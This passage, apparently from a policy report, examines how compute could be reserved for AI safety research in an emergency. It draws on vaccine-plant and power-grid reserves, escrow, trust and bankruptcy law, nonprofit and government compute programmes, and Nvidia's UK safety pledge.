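The United States had a similar reserve before COVID-19. In 2012, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up a programme with three sites that were supposed to produce vaccines and drugs quickly in a pandemic. One was Emergent BioSolutions' Bayview plant in Baltimore. GAO, the congressional audit agency, found that HHS had paid the sites only for small batches before the pandemic. It concluded that this underuse had kept the sites from fully developing their manufacturing abilities and had affected COVID-19 vaccine production.

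HHS awarded Emergent a $628 million contract in May 2020 to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. The contract required Emergent to keep its reserved capacity "in a state of readiness". *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes a plant that was far from ready. In April 2020, before the award, government inspectors found untrained employees and weak protection against contamination. Both vaccine companies found more faults in June. An Emergent executive wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement". Production still started in late July, and HHS added $30 million that month to reserve more of the plant.

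Inspectors had found the problem in time, but nobody withheld payment or delayed production until Emergent had fixed it. The HHS official in charge of preparedness later said he had not heard about the April findings before the award.

Bacteria then spoiled several batches in the autumn of 2020. In March 2021, Emergent told HHS that it had contaminated millions of doses by mixing up material from the two vaccines, and the government stopped production from April to July. Faults continued after the restart. In an August 2022 update, the Select Subcommittee put the waste at more than 525 million doses, and regulators had released a little over 180 million made before the stoppage. HHS ended the contract in November 2021. By then it had paid $330 million, and it did not ask for any of that money back because some doses had been usable.

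Emergent employees had also removed tags that marked possible quality problems just before an inspection in February 2021. WEIS Radio's *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds* quotes a company spokesperson saying that Emergent had been open with regulators and Congress. The Select Subcommittee's Democratic leaders had political reasons to criticise a Trump administration contract. But regulators in the EU, Canada and South Africa also judged in early 2022 that the plant did not meet their standards.

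### Lessons for a compute reserve

A custodian should test the reserve by calling for some of the compute without warning and giving it to safety researchers for real work. Four calls a year for 5,000 H100s, each lasting 48 hours, would use 960,000 GPU-hours, worth about $2.6 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The tests would show whether the chips exist, whether the network can carry a large job, and whether the researchers are ready to use them. Emergent had filled its plant with temporary workers who had little or no experience in pharmaceuticals, and a small institute that suddenly received 5,000 chips could also lack experienced staff.

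One good year of tests is fairly weak evidence that a supplier is reliable. A supplier that would fail one call in four still has a 32 percent chance of passing four in a row, and that chance falls below 5 percent only after eleven straight passes. Tests also measure whether a supplier is able to deliver, which was Emergent's problem, but not whether it will be willing to. A cloud provider might pass every test while rents are low and then refuse to hand over the compute when rents triple.

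The custodian should pay for readiness separately from the hours, as the EU does, and only after each successful test. The fee can be much lower than the cost of renting chips and leaving them idle. Renting 5,000 H100s for a year costs $120 million. If the provider can rent them to customers who pay 10 percent less and agree to leave at short notice, it loses only $12 million a year, and the fee has to cover little more than that. Readiness still becomes expensive if crunch time is far away, because over five years the fees would reach $60 million, as much as the 21.9 million hours in the earlier example would cost at today's price.

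Ordinary use between emergencies keeps the fee down and gives staff practice. GAO's finding suggests that the American sites were worse at making vaccines because they had made so few, whereas EU FAB relies on plants that are already busy. Similarly, a cluster that runs large jobs every week has engineers who know how to repair it. Ideally, some of those jobs would be safety research, so that the researchers learn to use the cluster before they depend on it.

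Penalties can probably influence a compute provider more directly than they influenced PJM's power stations. A penalty can't restart a power station that has frozen in a storm, so it works only if it leads the owner to protect the equipment and arrange fuel months earlier. A cloud provider that wants to give the chips to a richer customer can still change its mind on the day, so a large enough penalty should work until delivery.

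The provider must also expect that it would have to pay the penalty if it failed to deliver. A custodian that expected a cut like the one after Elliott would have to set the penalty 46 percent higher to collect the intended amount. PJM also collected slowly, and in September 2023, nine months after the storm, it had still not billed all the charges. A six-month crunch time would have ended by then, which is another reason to have the provider deposit the money in advance. PJM's bonuses are also worth copying. If the custodian offered a failed provider's deposit to any other provider that supplied extra hours, the others would have an immediate reason to help.

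Buyers can protect themselves against one bad plant by using several suppliers, as the EU did. The US government instead encouraged two vaccine companies to use the same factory, where one mistake stopped both. A custodian can also reserve extra capacity. If it needs 21.9 million hours and expects to lose 24 percent, the share PJM lost at the peak of the storm, it should reserve 28.8 million. But PJM's outages were correlated, because the same cold hit hundreds of gas-fired stations at once. Two cloud providers could also fail together, since they may rent space in the same building or depend on the same power line, so the custodian should check where the chips are as well as who owns them.

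### Where the comparison breaks down

A grid operator can meter the power that each station delivers. A custodian can also meter GPU-hours, but it wants useful safety research, which nobody can meter. A provider could deliver every hour on time while the researchers learned nothing. Vaccines fall somewhere in between because laboratories can test a batch, but a supplier can make inspection harder, as the missing tags at Bayview show.

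The grid operator PJM pays some customers to use less electricity in an emergency, but it can only estimate how much they would have used otherwise. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) recommends reviewing whether the calculation accurately reflects how much these customers help the grid. Crediting a lab for extra safety compute is difficult for the same reason, since one has to know how much compute it would have devoted to safety anyway. Penalties in a compute contract should therefore depend on hours, chips and access, which outsiders can count, and the quality of the research needs a separate check.

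Chips also become outdated much faster than power stations, which can run for decades. If a custodian signed an eight-year contract for a particular chip, matching the longest contracts in EU FAB, it would probably end up with hardware that no frontier lab wanted. It could instead copy PJM's timetable and hold an auction every year for capacity three years ahead, asking for chips as new as those the labs will be using. At each auction it could also drop suppliers that had failed their test calls.

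That threat is weaker for compute than for electricity. The owner of a power station that fails one winter still wants to sell capacity for the next, and PJM can improve its rules after each storm. But there may be only one crunch time, so a provider that breaks its promise during it may not expect another auction. A custodian that discovers a flaw in its contract may also have no chance to correct it.

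## Custodians outside the lab: escrow agents, trusts and nonprofits

A custodian has to watch over a reserve for years and then enforce it within days. It could be a commercial escrow agent, a trust, a nonprofit with a cluster, or a foundation tied to the lab. No lab is known to have used one for this purpose. The closest example comes from Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised British AI safety researchers $250 million of compute over five years. At $2.74 an hour, $50 million a year would rent about 18 million H100-hours. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that the compute will come from Nvidia's own cloud partners, and that Nvidia had not yet chosen them or agreed terms. Nvidia also announced no custodian to keep part of the compute for crunch time.

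### Four ways to divide control

A cluster's title holder legally owns the chips and can sell them or borrow against them. The key holder has the administrator passwords and access to the building, and so decides in practice what the chips run. The beneficiary is the person or group entitled to the computing time. A lab with its own data centre has all three roles, and each custody design gives some of them to another party.

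| Design | Title | Keys | Benefit | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial escrow agent | The depositor, until the release condition occurs | The agent holds documents or passwords, and a cloud provider runs the machines | The institute named in the agreement | The lab objects, and the agent waits for a court |
| Trust | The trustees | An operator hired by the trustees | Named institutes, or safety research in general | Trustees lack technical staff, or the deed ties their hands |
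| Nonprofit with a cluster | The nonprofit if it buys chips, the cloud provider if it rents | The nonprofit's engineers, together with any provider | Researchers whom the nonprofit selects | Funding ends, or the chips age |
| Foundation tied to the lab | The foundation owns money or shares, and the lab keeps its chips | The lab | Whoever the foundation's directors choose | The lab refuses, and the directors accept it |

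Software suppliers already deposit source code with escrow agents, who give it to customers if the supplier goes out of business. Escrow agents like banks and law firms don't run data centres, so a lab would have to deposit something they can keep on file, such as its rights under a cloud contract. Suppose the lab reserves 21.9 million GPU-hours and deposits the contract. When the release condition occurs, the institute notifies the agent, which checks the evidence and transfers the contract. The cloud provider then opens accounts for the researchers.

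Most of these steps are routine, but the agent's check can take months. Escrow agents charge modest fees for following instructions and try to avoid judging disputes. If the lab claims the condition hasn't occurred, a typical agreement lets the agent hold the deposit or ask a court to decide, so the lab can delay the release just by objecting. The agreement could instead require the agent to release the hours as soon as a named expert certifies that the condition has occurred, and let the lab sue for money afterwards. Passwords are a poor choice of deposit if the machines are in the lab's own building, because the lab can change the passwords.

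In a trust, a trustee holds legal title and controls the property but must manage it in the interests of the beneficiaries, who hold equitable title, according to Quimbee's *General Nature and Composition of the Estate*. Unlike an escrow agent, who follows instructions, a trustee can use judgement. Trustees could buy chips with a funder's money, hire an operator and rent out the machines until crunch time, then give researchers the computing time. The rent would pay for electricity and replacements.

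US trustees must normally diversify a trust's investments, so a trust that owns only ageing chips needs an exception in its deed. In most US states, the person who creates a trust can also revoke it unless the deed makes it irrevocable, so a lab could keep the power to take its compute back by leaving that term out. A private trust usually needs beneficiaries who can go to court to enforce it. A trust for a general purpose usually has to be charitable, and is then enforced mainly by a state's attorney general. Research published for everyone should qualify as charitable, but a trust that served only the lab's own safety team might not, because the lab would profit from it.

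A nonprofit can move faster because it owns or rents the compute and its directors choose the projects. But researchers have no right to the compute hours unless the nonprofit signs separate contracts. The directors can sell the chips or use the hours early on something else within the nonprofit's mission.

A foundation and a trust have influence over the two best-known frontier labs. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of OpenAI's shares when the company reorganised in October 2025, and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect company directors. Neither body is known to hold compute for safety research. To support a project, such a body could sell shares and rent chips elsewhere, but it would then be acting as an ordinary funder. It could also ask the lab for compute, but the request would go through the same kind of internal budget that left Superalignment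 short of compute. It may, however, be able to get researchers access to the lab's models, which an outside funder can't buy.

### If the lab goes bankrupt

Labs and GPU rental companies spend heavily before the revenue arrives, so a reserve meant to last several years has to survive the failure of either. When a US company files for bankruptcy, its property goes into an "estate" used to pay its creditors. Under section 541 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2011), the estate includes the company's interests in property "wherever located and by whomever held", so moving a lab's chips to another building does not protect them.

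A trust can protect reserved chips if the lab goes bankrupt, because the bankruptcy estate receives only what the lab had. Suppose a lab gives 5,000 chips to trustees but continues to run them in its own data centre. If the lab fails, its creditors have no claim to the chips, because the trustees own them and hold them for the researchers' benefit. Much the same happens if the lab keeps legal title and acts as trustee itself. Under Section 541(d) of the US Bankruptcy Code, the estate then receives the legal title but not the benefit of the chips. In either case, the trustees may need the court's permission to collect the chips, since bankruptcy automatically stops people from removing things from the company's possession.

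The trustees also have to show which chips are theirs. Notes printed with the statute describe a similar problem with taxes that employers withhold from wages and hold in trust for the government. If an employer mixes that money with its own and nobody can trace it, the government may lose it to the other creditors. The same could happen with chips if a lab treats its compute as one fungible pool, as Anthropic does. A promise of "5,000 of our chips" doesn't identify particular chips, so the trustees need a list of serial numbers and preferably separate racks.

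Escrow can also keep property out of the bankruptcy estate, but calling an agreement an escrow is not enough. According to *Escrow Agreements* (Herman, 2020), courts look at who set up, paid for, controls and benefits from the arrangement, and at its purpose. In *Harris v. Nelson (In Re Dunn)*, a court quoted Florida's rule that the depositor keeps legal title until the condition occurs. Even so, money that a company deposits for the benefit of others generally stays out of its estate.

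The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Should Escrow Accounts Funded by the Debtor be Property of the Estate* describes a property developer that paid money into escrow and could withdraw it after proving that it had built water and sewage facilities. The developer went bankrupt before building them, and the court held that it had only a contingent right to the money, which depended on finishing the work. If a lab deposited $60 million for safety compute on similar terms and then went bankrupt, its creditors would get the money only if the conditions for returning it to the lab were met.

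Two other cases that Herman compares suggest how to write those conditions. In *Expert South Tulsa*, a company could draw on an escrow account only after it had completed specified improvements to its land. The courts treated this as a true escrow because the test was objective and the company had no discretion over it. In *Vienna Park Properties*, a manager chosen by the company could decide how to spend the money, and the account in fact served as security for a lender. The lender had not taken the legal steps that make such security valid against other creditors, so it lost its claim and the company could use the money in its bankruptcy. A compute escrow that opens "when the lab's board considers it appropriate" looks too much like the account in *Vienna Park*, because the lab would control the release.

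A lab also can't put off the transfer until it fails. Under section 541(c), a clause that takes property away from a company because it has become insolvent doesn't keep that property out of the estate. So a contract that passes the lab's chips to an institute "if the lab enters bankruptcy" would probably leave them in the estate.

Courts can sometimes reverse transfers that a company made before its bankruptcy. For a gift by a company that was already insolvent, federal law reaches back two years, and state law often reaches further. With escrow, the relevant date can be either the deposit or the release. In one case that Herman cites, the company had already given up part of its interest when it created the escrow, so the later payment took nothing of value from its creditors. In another, the escrow did not change ownership, and the court treated the payment out of escrow as the relevant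 transfer. A lab that deposits compute in 2027 should therefore give up real rights that year. Otherwise, if the compute is released in 2029 and the lab goes bankrupt two months later, the researchers could have to defend their compute hours in court.

### If the cloud provider goes bankrupt

Prepaying for a provider's future service protects a customer much less than putting chips in a trust, because the customer owns only a promise and no particular chip. Under section 365 of the bankruptcy code, a bankrupt company can usually abandon a contract that both sides still have to perform. This counts as a breach, and the customer joins the unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after secured lenders have taken the value of their collateral. A customer that has paid everything in advance brings in no more money, so the company's managers have little reason to keep serving that customer.

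Suppose a custodian has $60 million to buy 21.9 million H100-hours at $2.74 each. Rents then halve to $1.37, and the provider fails before delivering any hours. The custodian has an unsecured claim for a refund of whatever it prepaid, and we assume for illustration that it eventually recovers 10 cents on the dollar. The table shows what it can still buy, ignoring interest.

| How the custodian paid | Money it has left | GPU-hours it can buy |
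|---|---|---|
| All in advance | $6 million | 4.4 million |
| 20 percent in advance, the rest in escrow | $49.2 million | 35.9 million |
| Nothing in advance, all in escrow | $60 million | 43.8 million |

Creditors may wait years for their 10 cents, so in the first row the custodian would probably have nothing during crunch time. Escrow protects the money well here, but it doesn't give the provider cash to buy chips. A prepayment of 15 to 25 percent, the usual range among CoreWeave's customers, may be needed to get the capacity built.

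Companies that rent out GPUs often borrow against the chips, which makes the customer's position worse. The loan gives the lender a security interest, the right to be paid from those chips if the borrower defaults. Outside bankruptcy, a US lender can then take the chips and sell or lease them. Once the company files for bankruptcy, the lender normally has to ask the court first, but it keeps its priority over the value of the chips. The court can also approve a sale of the whole cluster, and the buyer, which could be a frontier lab, generally need not honour contracts with safety researchers that it didn't take over.

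A custodian can ask the lender for a non-disturbance agreement. These are common in commercial property, where the lender promises that tenants who keep paying can stay if it takes over the building. A similar promise for compute would have to bind anyone who bought the chips from the lender, and should also require someone to keep the power on and the machines repaired. Alternatively, the custodian can take its own security interest, but must register it properly. This interest would usually rank behind those of the main lenders, so the custodian might recover nothing.

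A custodian can avoid much of this by owning the chips and paying a data centre company to house them. If that company fails, the custodian still has its chips, though it needs another building with enough power and a fast network. It must also avoid pledging the chips as collateral for its own loans, because a nonprofit's creditors can claim its property too. Under Section 541(f), a bankrupt US charity may transfer property to a commercial company only under the conditions that would have applied outside bankruptcy. This offers some protection, but it doesn't stop a lab from buying the chips at a fair price.

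### The nonprofits that supply compute today

Organisations outside the labs already provide compute for safety research, but on a small scale and for immediate use. According to its *Compute Cluster* page, the Center for AI Safety offers researchers free use of 80 A100s, chips one generation older than the H100. An earlier version of the page listed 256 and limited new outside applications to researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Eighty chips running nonstop for six months provide about 350,000 chip-hours, less than a sixtieth of the 21.9 million in the example above.

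By the end of 2024 the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety, including work showing how to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models automatically. *DevOps Engineer*, a job advertisement from the center, describes the cluster as cloud-based and says the engineer will maintain it with the cloud provider. So the nonprofit chooses the users and helps them run their jobs, while another company supplies the machines. This arrangement would suit a reserve too, but the nonprofit could lose access to the machines if the provider fails or won't renew the contract.

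Resolution, a nonprofit that works on rigorous alignment research, has a far larger budget. It received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), of which $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs. The money will pay for salaries, tokens for AI models that help with the reasoning, and GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution plans no large training runs.

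The conditional $52 million resembles a reserve in that the funder holds back money until the researchers can use it. At $2.74 an hour, all of it would buy 19 million H100-hours. But because the grant is money rather than compute, Resolution bears the risk that compute will be expensive or unavailable at crunch time. The conditions are also tied to Resolution's own growth rather than to how dangerous AI has become. The grant is still impressive as a way of supplying researchers quickly, since Coefficient Giving confirmed it six weeks after the first conversation.

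Among smaller offers, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) announces up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme combines grants, compute and office space at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Such programmes help researchers start now, and those researchers could later make good use of reserved compute.

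Money for larger custodians may come from the labs' own success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next large increase in safety philanthropy to the stock market listings of two AI companies. Resolution similarly thinks an enormous influx may come through the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's listing. This timing would help, because donors would have the most to give when AI companies are doing well and compute is likely to be expensive. But a donor whose wealth consists of lab shares may hesitate to fund a custodian that will take compute from that lab, so the custodian should get the money early and irrevocably.

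### Just Compute and the case for cash

The *Just Compute* proposal would use billions of dollars in donations to create a much larger version of the Center for AI Safety's cluster. Donors could direct their gifts to particular fields, perhaps with a fixed share set aside for whatever the nonprofit considered most important. *Just Compute* also presents buying chips as a safety measure in itself, since frontier labs can't use the chips the nonprofit buys.

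That second benefit is probably tiny. At the prices given earlier, $1 billion pays for about 9,600 modern chips with the buildings and equipment they need, or roughly 1 percent of the million chips the lab in the earlier example starts with. Even if the lab lost all 9,600 and couldn't buy others, Gan's formula implies that capability research would slow by about half a percent, or less than three days over 18 months. Giving safety researchers up to 84 million chip-hours a year is a much better reason to buy the chips.

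In the discussion of *Just Compute*, one participant asked why a single organisation should buy chips, run a data centre and judge grant applications. Researchers given cash could choose any cloud provider, or hire an assistant if they needed one more than chips. The proposal's author conceded that running a data centre probably made no sense and would involve "way too much overhead", but had considered it because compute might otherwise become unavailable and because renting would mostly displace other cloud customers rather than reduce the labs' chip supply. The author was not very worried about researchers preferring cash, since a specialised organisation could be efficient and easy to explain to donors.

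The objection is strong for ordinary research, because a researcher knows better than a distant nonprofit whether the project lacks chips or people, and even free chips can go unused if nobody pays for storage, ordinary servers and an engineer. It is weaker for a reserve, because providers can sell out, as the market showed in early 2026, and a researcher with cash then can't rent from any cloud. The worry about availability was therefore sound, even though owning a data centre was an expensive answer to it. A nonprofit could own the chips and have a specialist run them, or reserve hours under a long contract. In either case, it could add some cash to each allocation for everything else the experiment needs.

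### Chips without the strongest models

An outside custodian may have thousands of chips but no right to use the lab's best models. This matters less for research on general methods, which can use open-weight models. But at crunch time, safety researchers need to examine the systems that might be dangerous, and they want the most capable models to help with the research. In Gan's scenario, AI's contribution to research productivity rises tenfold in 18 months. If it grows at a constant percentage rate, models six months behind the lab's would contribute less than half as much.

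Guaranteed access is the simplest remedy. The lab keeps the model on its own machines, and researchers send it questions or tasks over the internet. A contract could promise the institute access to each new model within seven days after the lab's own researchers start using it, at the same speed and without the filters meant for the public. Researchers need the filters removed because safety testing often involves requests that would get an ordinary customer's account closed. The lab should also agree not to read the institute's work, except when security requires it.

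However, the model runs on the lab's chips under this arrangement, so the custodian's own cluster can't add capacity. The custodian needs a claim on tokens, or an agreement that the lab will dedicate some of its chips to the institute. Ordinary access also doesn't let researchers study the model's internal calculations or retrain it. A lab could offer tools for both, but it could also withdraw all access within minutes.

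If the custodian holds a copy of the model, the lab can't cut researchers off so easily. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least 13 chips, and in practice probably 16, to leave room for the text it is working on. A reserve of 5,000 H100s could run about 310 copies, each of which can handle many tasks at once. The lab would also have to supply the software that runs the model, and some labs design their software for chips other than Nvidia's.

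A second copy also gives thieves a second target, and a lab could reasonably refuse to hand its most valuable and perhaps most dangerous model to a small nonprofit. To reduce the risk, the custodian could store the weights encrypted and divide the key so that any two of three parties (the lab, the custodian and an independent security company) can decrypt them. The lab then can't block access alone, and a thief who breaks into one organisation gets nothing usable. Once the model is running, the institute needs strict security too, possibly including machines with no internet connection. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes government-owned facilities of this kind, with places for outside scientists to run tests. The lab also has to deposit every new model, because a copy from the day of signing would soon be outdated.

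Researchers can also work with the model inside the lab. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) describes a four-month fellowship for safety researchers that provides a mentor and about $15,000 a month in compute. That would keep seven or eight H100s running continuously at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

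Researchers who work inside the lab don't need the weights sent anywhere, and the lab's engineers can help when something breaks. But the lab controls the researchers' accounts, their computing budget and often what they may publish. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked inside the company and still ran short of chips. A custodian could pay for visiting researchers and reserve chips for them within the lab, but the lab would still control their access.

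Guaranteed access to the model probably suits most research done by AI systems, since it requires no second copy of the weights. Depositing the weights is worth the security risk mainly for interpretability and retraining, or as a fallback if the lab stops cooperating. The custodian should settle both arrangements with the lab when it arranges the compute, while the lab still wants credit for setting up a reserve.

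If a lab withholds its unreleased model, researchers can't buy access elsewhere, as they sometimes can with GPU-hours. A court might therefore be more willing to order the lab to provide the model, though probably not quickly. The lab could instead deposit money that it forfeits for every day it withholds the model. US courts enforce agreed damages more readily when the real loss is hard to calculate, and the loss to safety researchers from a month without access would be very hard to calculate.

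## Compute owned or allocated by governments

A government can also act as custodian. It can own machines or hold a right to hours on machines that companies own and, unlike a trust or nonprofit, it can pass a law that makes companies reserve part of their compute. Many governments own machines and a few pay for hours on private ones, but none appears to have made AI companies reserve compute for safety research. No public programme appears to be holding compute back for crunch time.

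### Machines that governments own

Britain has come closest to giving safety research a claim on state-owned chips. Its AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded supercomputers that researchers can apply to use. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, of the same generation as the H100. Nvidia's *The AI Makers* calls it the country's most powerful AI supercomputer and says that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, funded it. At 90 percent utilisation, it yields about 43 million GPU-hours a year, so the whole machine could supply almost all of the 21.9 million hours in the earlier example within six months.

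In November 2023 the British government promised priority access to these machines to its new AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models and has since become the AI Security Institute. The announcement did not specify a number of hours or whose jobs would wait. Priority can help a lot on a busy machine, but without a set number of hours the institute can't show that it got less than it was promised. The institute has also looked elsewhere for compute. When it launched a fund for outside alignment research in 2025, Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million of cloud credits for the projects.

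The United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, federal agencies offer time on their supercomputers, and companies donate cloud credits and access to models. The pilot's first call for proposals focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but later calls were broader. By late 2025 the pilot had supported more than 600 projects. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full version. In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run an operations centre, with up to $35 million over five years that would pay for staff and coordination but not for a large cluster.

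California is planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but has not built it yet. A 2025 state law, SB 53, provides for a consortium of academics, labour representatives and technical experts to design it. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

The European Union shares the cost of supercomputers with member countries through a joint body called EuroHPC. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of the time on each machine, and the host country and its partners allocate the rest. By October 2025, EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which combine computing time with technical help, mainly for start-ups and researchers.

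| Programme | Machines | Who decides on access | What safety research can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI (5,448 chips), Dawn (about 1,000) and later additions | UKRI and the science ministry | Priority for the AI Security Institute, with no published amount |
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Time on federal machines, plus company donations | NSF and partner agencies | Time through open competition |
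| CalCompute | None yet | The consortium is to propose rules | Safe AI is part of its legal purpose |
| EuroHPC | JUPITER (about 24,000 chips) and others | EuroHPC and the host countries | Time through open competition |

Even if a government gave safety researchers one of these machines outright, they would have far less than the 4 billion GPU-hours that Gan's scenario implies for a lab starting with a million chips. Isambard-AI provides about 1 percent of that in a year, and JUPITER about 5 percent. These machines could support substantial outside research, but they can't replace a reserve inside the labs.

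### Nvidia's pledge to Britain

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia announced a pledge of $250 million in compute for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Researchers are to get the same value of compute each year, on machines in Britain. According to Dina, the $250 million is a valuation of the compute rather than a price anyone has agreed to pay.

Most of the compute is meant for the wider British safety research community. The rest will go to Imperial College London and two university-led laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not disclose how much each would get. A week later, Imperial hadn't given any details of its projects, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) in the college's student newspaper.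 These accounts also don't name the people who will choose among applicants from the wider community and so decide what most of the compute is used for.

The compute may not all go to safety research in the sense used here. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) describes BOLD as developing ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and work alongside people, and SOFAIR as exploring new open-source architectures. Both lines of work could easily make AI more capable. Nvidia says the compute is for making AI agents safer and more secure. The two laboratories may well use their share that way, but someone would have to check how they use it.

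At $2.74 per H100-hour, $50 million a year buys the 18 million hours mentioned earlier, or about 2,080 chips running nonstop. At the median advertised price of $3.53, it buys 14 million. If Nvidia supplies B200s and values them at the September rent of $6.75 an hour, researchers get 7.4 million hours on better chips. Because the pledge is in dollars, a rise in rents could reduce the hours further unless Nvidia fixes the prices in advance.

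The amount is generous for academic researchers but small for a frontier lab. Nvidia's $50 million is about 2 percent of the average yearly value of OpenAI's $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave. AIwire (2025) reports that a second agreement was worth up to another $4 billion through 2029, and CoreWeave is one of several OpenAI suppliers. OpenAI was also aiming for two million GPUs at its Stargate data centres, according to ITPro's *UK to host largest European GPU cluster*, and the 2,080 chips would be 0.1 percent of that number.

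When Nvidia announced the pledge, nobody could enforce it because the company had signed no contracts. English law generally doesn't enforce a promise to give something for nothing unless the giver makes it in a deed, a formal document signed in front of a witness. The government could therefore ask Nvidia to sign a deed that names a custodian and states the number of hours.

The deed should also specify where the chips will come from. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to buy any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, according to AIwire. If Nvidia used such spare capacity for its donation, the compute would cost it little extra. But providers run out of spare capacity when demand rises, so researchers could lose the compute when their work is most urgent.

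A firm contract could turn the pledge into a small reserve if it let researchers use their compute early, a right Nvidia has not announced. If they could use two years' worth within six months, they would get 36.5 million H100-hours in that time, but the partners would need to supply 8,300 chips at once instead of 2,080. Until then, the partners could rent the other 6,200 to customers who agree to give them up at short notice.

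### Rights to hours on private machines

A government can pay for hours on private machines instead of relying on donations. India's national AI programme subsidises researchers and start-ups that rent chips from private providers. By late 2025 it offered more than 38,000 GPUs at an average of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. The subsidy lowers the price of compute now, but doesn't give the state a right to call for it in an emergency.

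The US military has had such a right over aircraft since the 1950s. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise planes and crews for emergencies, and in return they can compete for the government's ordinary transport contracts. The airlines keep flying the planes until the military calls them up. In August 2021, the military called up 18 planes from six airlines to help move people who had fled Afghanistan, and the airlines supplied them. There is no evidence this strong yet that providers would deliver under compute contracts. However, 18 planes were a tiny part of the airlines' fleets, and the pandemic had reduced demand for travel, whereas cloud providers would be giving up chips when customers wanted them most.

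Governments buy a lot of cloud computing, so they could offer providers a similar exchange. They also control planning permission and influence grid connections, both of which data centre builders badly need. In 2025, Nvidia announced that its partners would build and run large data centres in Britain by the end of 2026, with as many as 120,000 GPUs, partly to serve OpenAI's models. Hosting these data centres doesn't give the British government any right to use the chips. If it had negotiated for 2 percent of the planned chips in return for quick planning approval, it could call on up to 2,400, somewhat more than Nvidia's pledge would rent at H100 prices. The best time to negotiate is before construction, while the company still needs something from the government.

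### Making companies reserve a share

The United States already requires satellite television companies to reserve some of their capacity, which, like compute, can't be stored. Under a 1992 law, they have to set aside between 4 and 7 percent of their channels for non-commercial educational programmes, and the regulator chose 4 percent. A company can use a reserved channel for anything until an educational broadcaster needs it. The company then has to offer the broadcaster a reasonable price and can't control what it shows.

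A compute law could work in much the same way. If it required labs to reserve 4 percent of their chips, a lab with a million chips would have to reserve 40,000, but could use them for customers or its own research until safety researchers claimed them. At full use, the reserved chips would provide 350 million GPU-hours a year, 19 times as many as could be rented with Nvidia's pledge. Those hours would be worth about $960 million at $2.74 each, so a government would have to decide whether to pay for them. If it paid nothing, a US lab could argue in court that the government had taken its property without compensation.

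The satellite rule favours outsiders, and a compute law probably should too. If a lab's own safety work counted, a 4 percent requirement might change nothing at a lab like Anthropic, which estimated that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute. The 25 percent in the AI Futures Project's example would be harder to meet with existing work. The satellite regulator only has to decide whether a programme is educational. Safety research is harder to define and check, as Cotra warned, and giving the hours to named outside institutes solves only part of that problem.

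Unlike a single lab's reserve, a mandate also binds the lab's domestic rivals. Such a law could apply to the companies that have the heaviest duties under SB 53, which are developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. Foreign labs could still race ahead, and a company might move its chips abroad unless the law counted its compute worldwide.

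The US government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord that *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments to safety practices. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these promises requires a company to provide compute for safety research.

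Trump called the accord "morally binding", so it has the same force as OpenAI's 2023 pledge if a company changes its mind. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation. The signatories do accept in the text that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. A company could add a compute commitment to the accord's procedures without waiting for a law. The auditor would count the compute hours the company's safety teams receive and report any shortfall to the board committee.

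### Switching a public machine to urgent work

Most public programmes award time through competitions that take weeks or months, which is too slow for an emergency. In the 2000s, Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago built a faster system, called SPRUCE, for urgent calculations such as storm forecasts. Approved scientists received electronic "right-of-way tokens" in advance. When a scientist activated one, the scientist's job moved to the front of the queue or, on machines whose operators allowed it, interrupted other people's jobs. The scientists tested their programs on each machine beforehand so that they would not lose the first days of an emergency to software faults.

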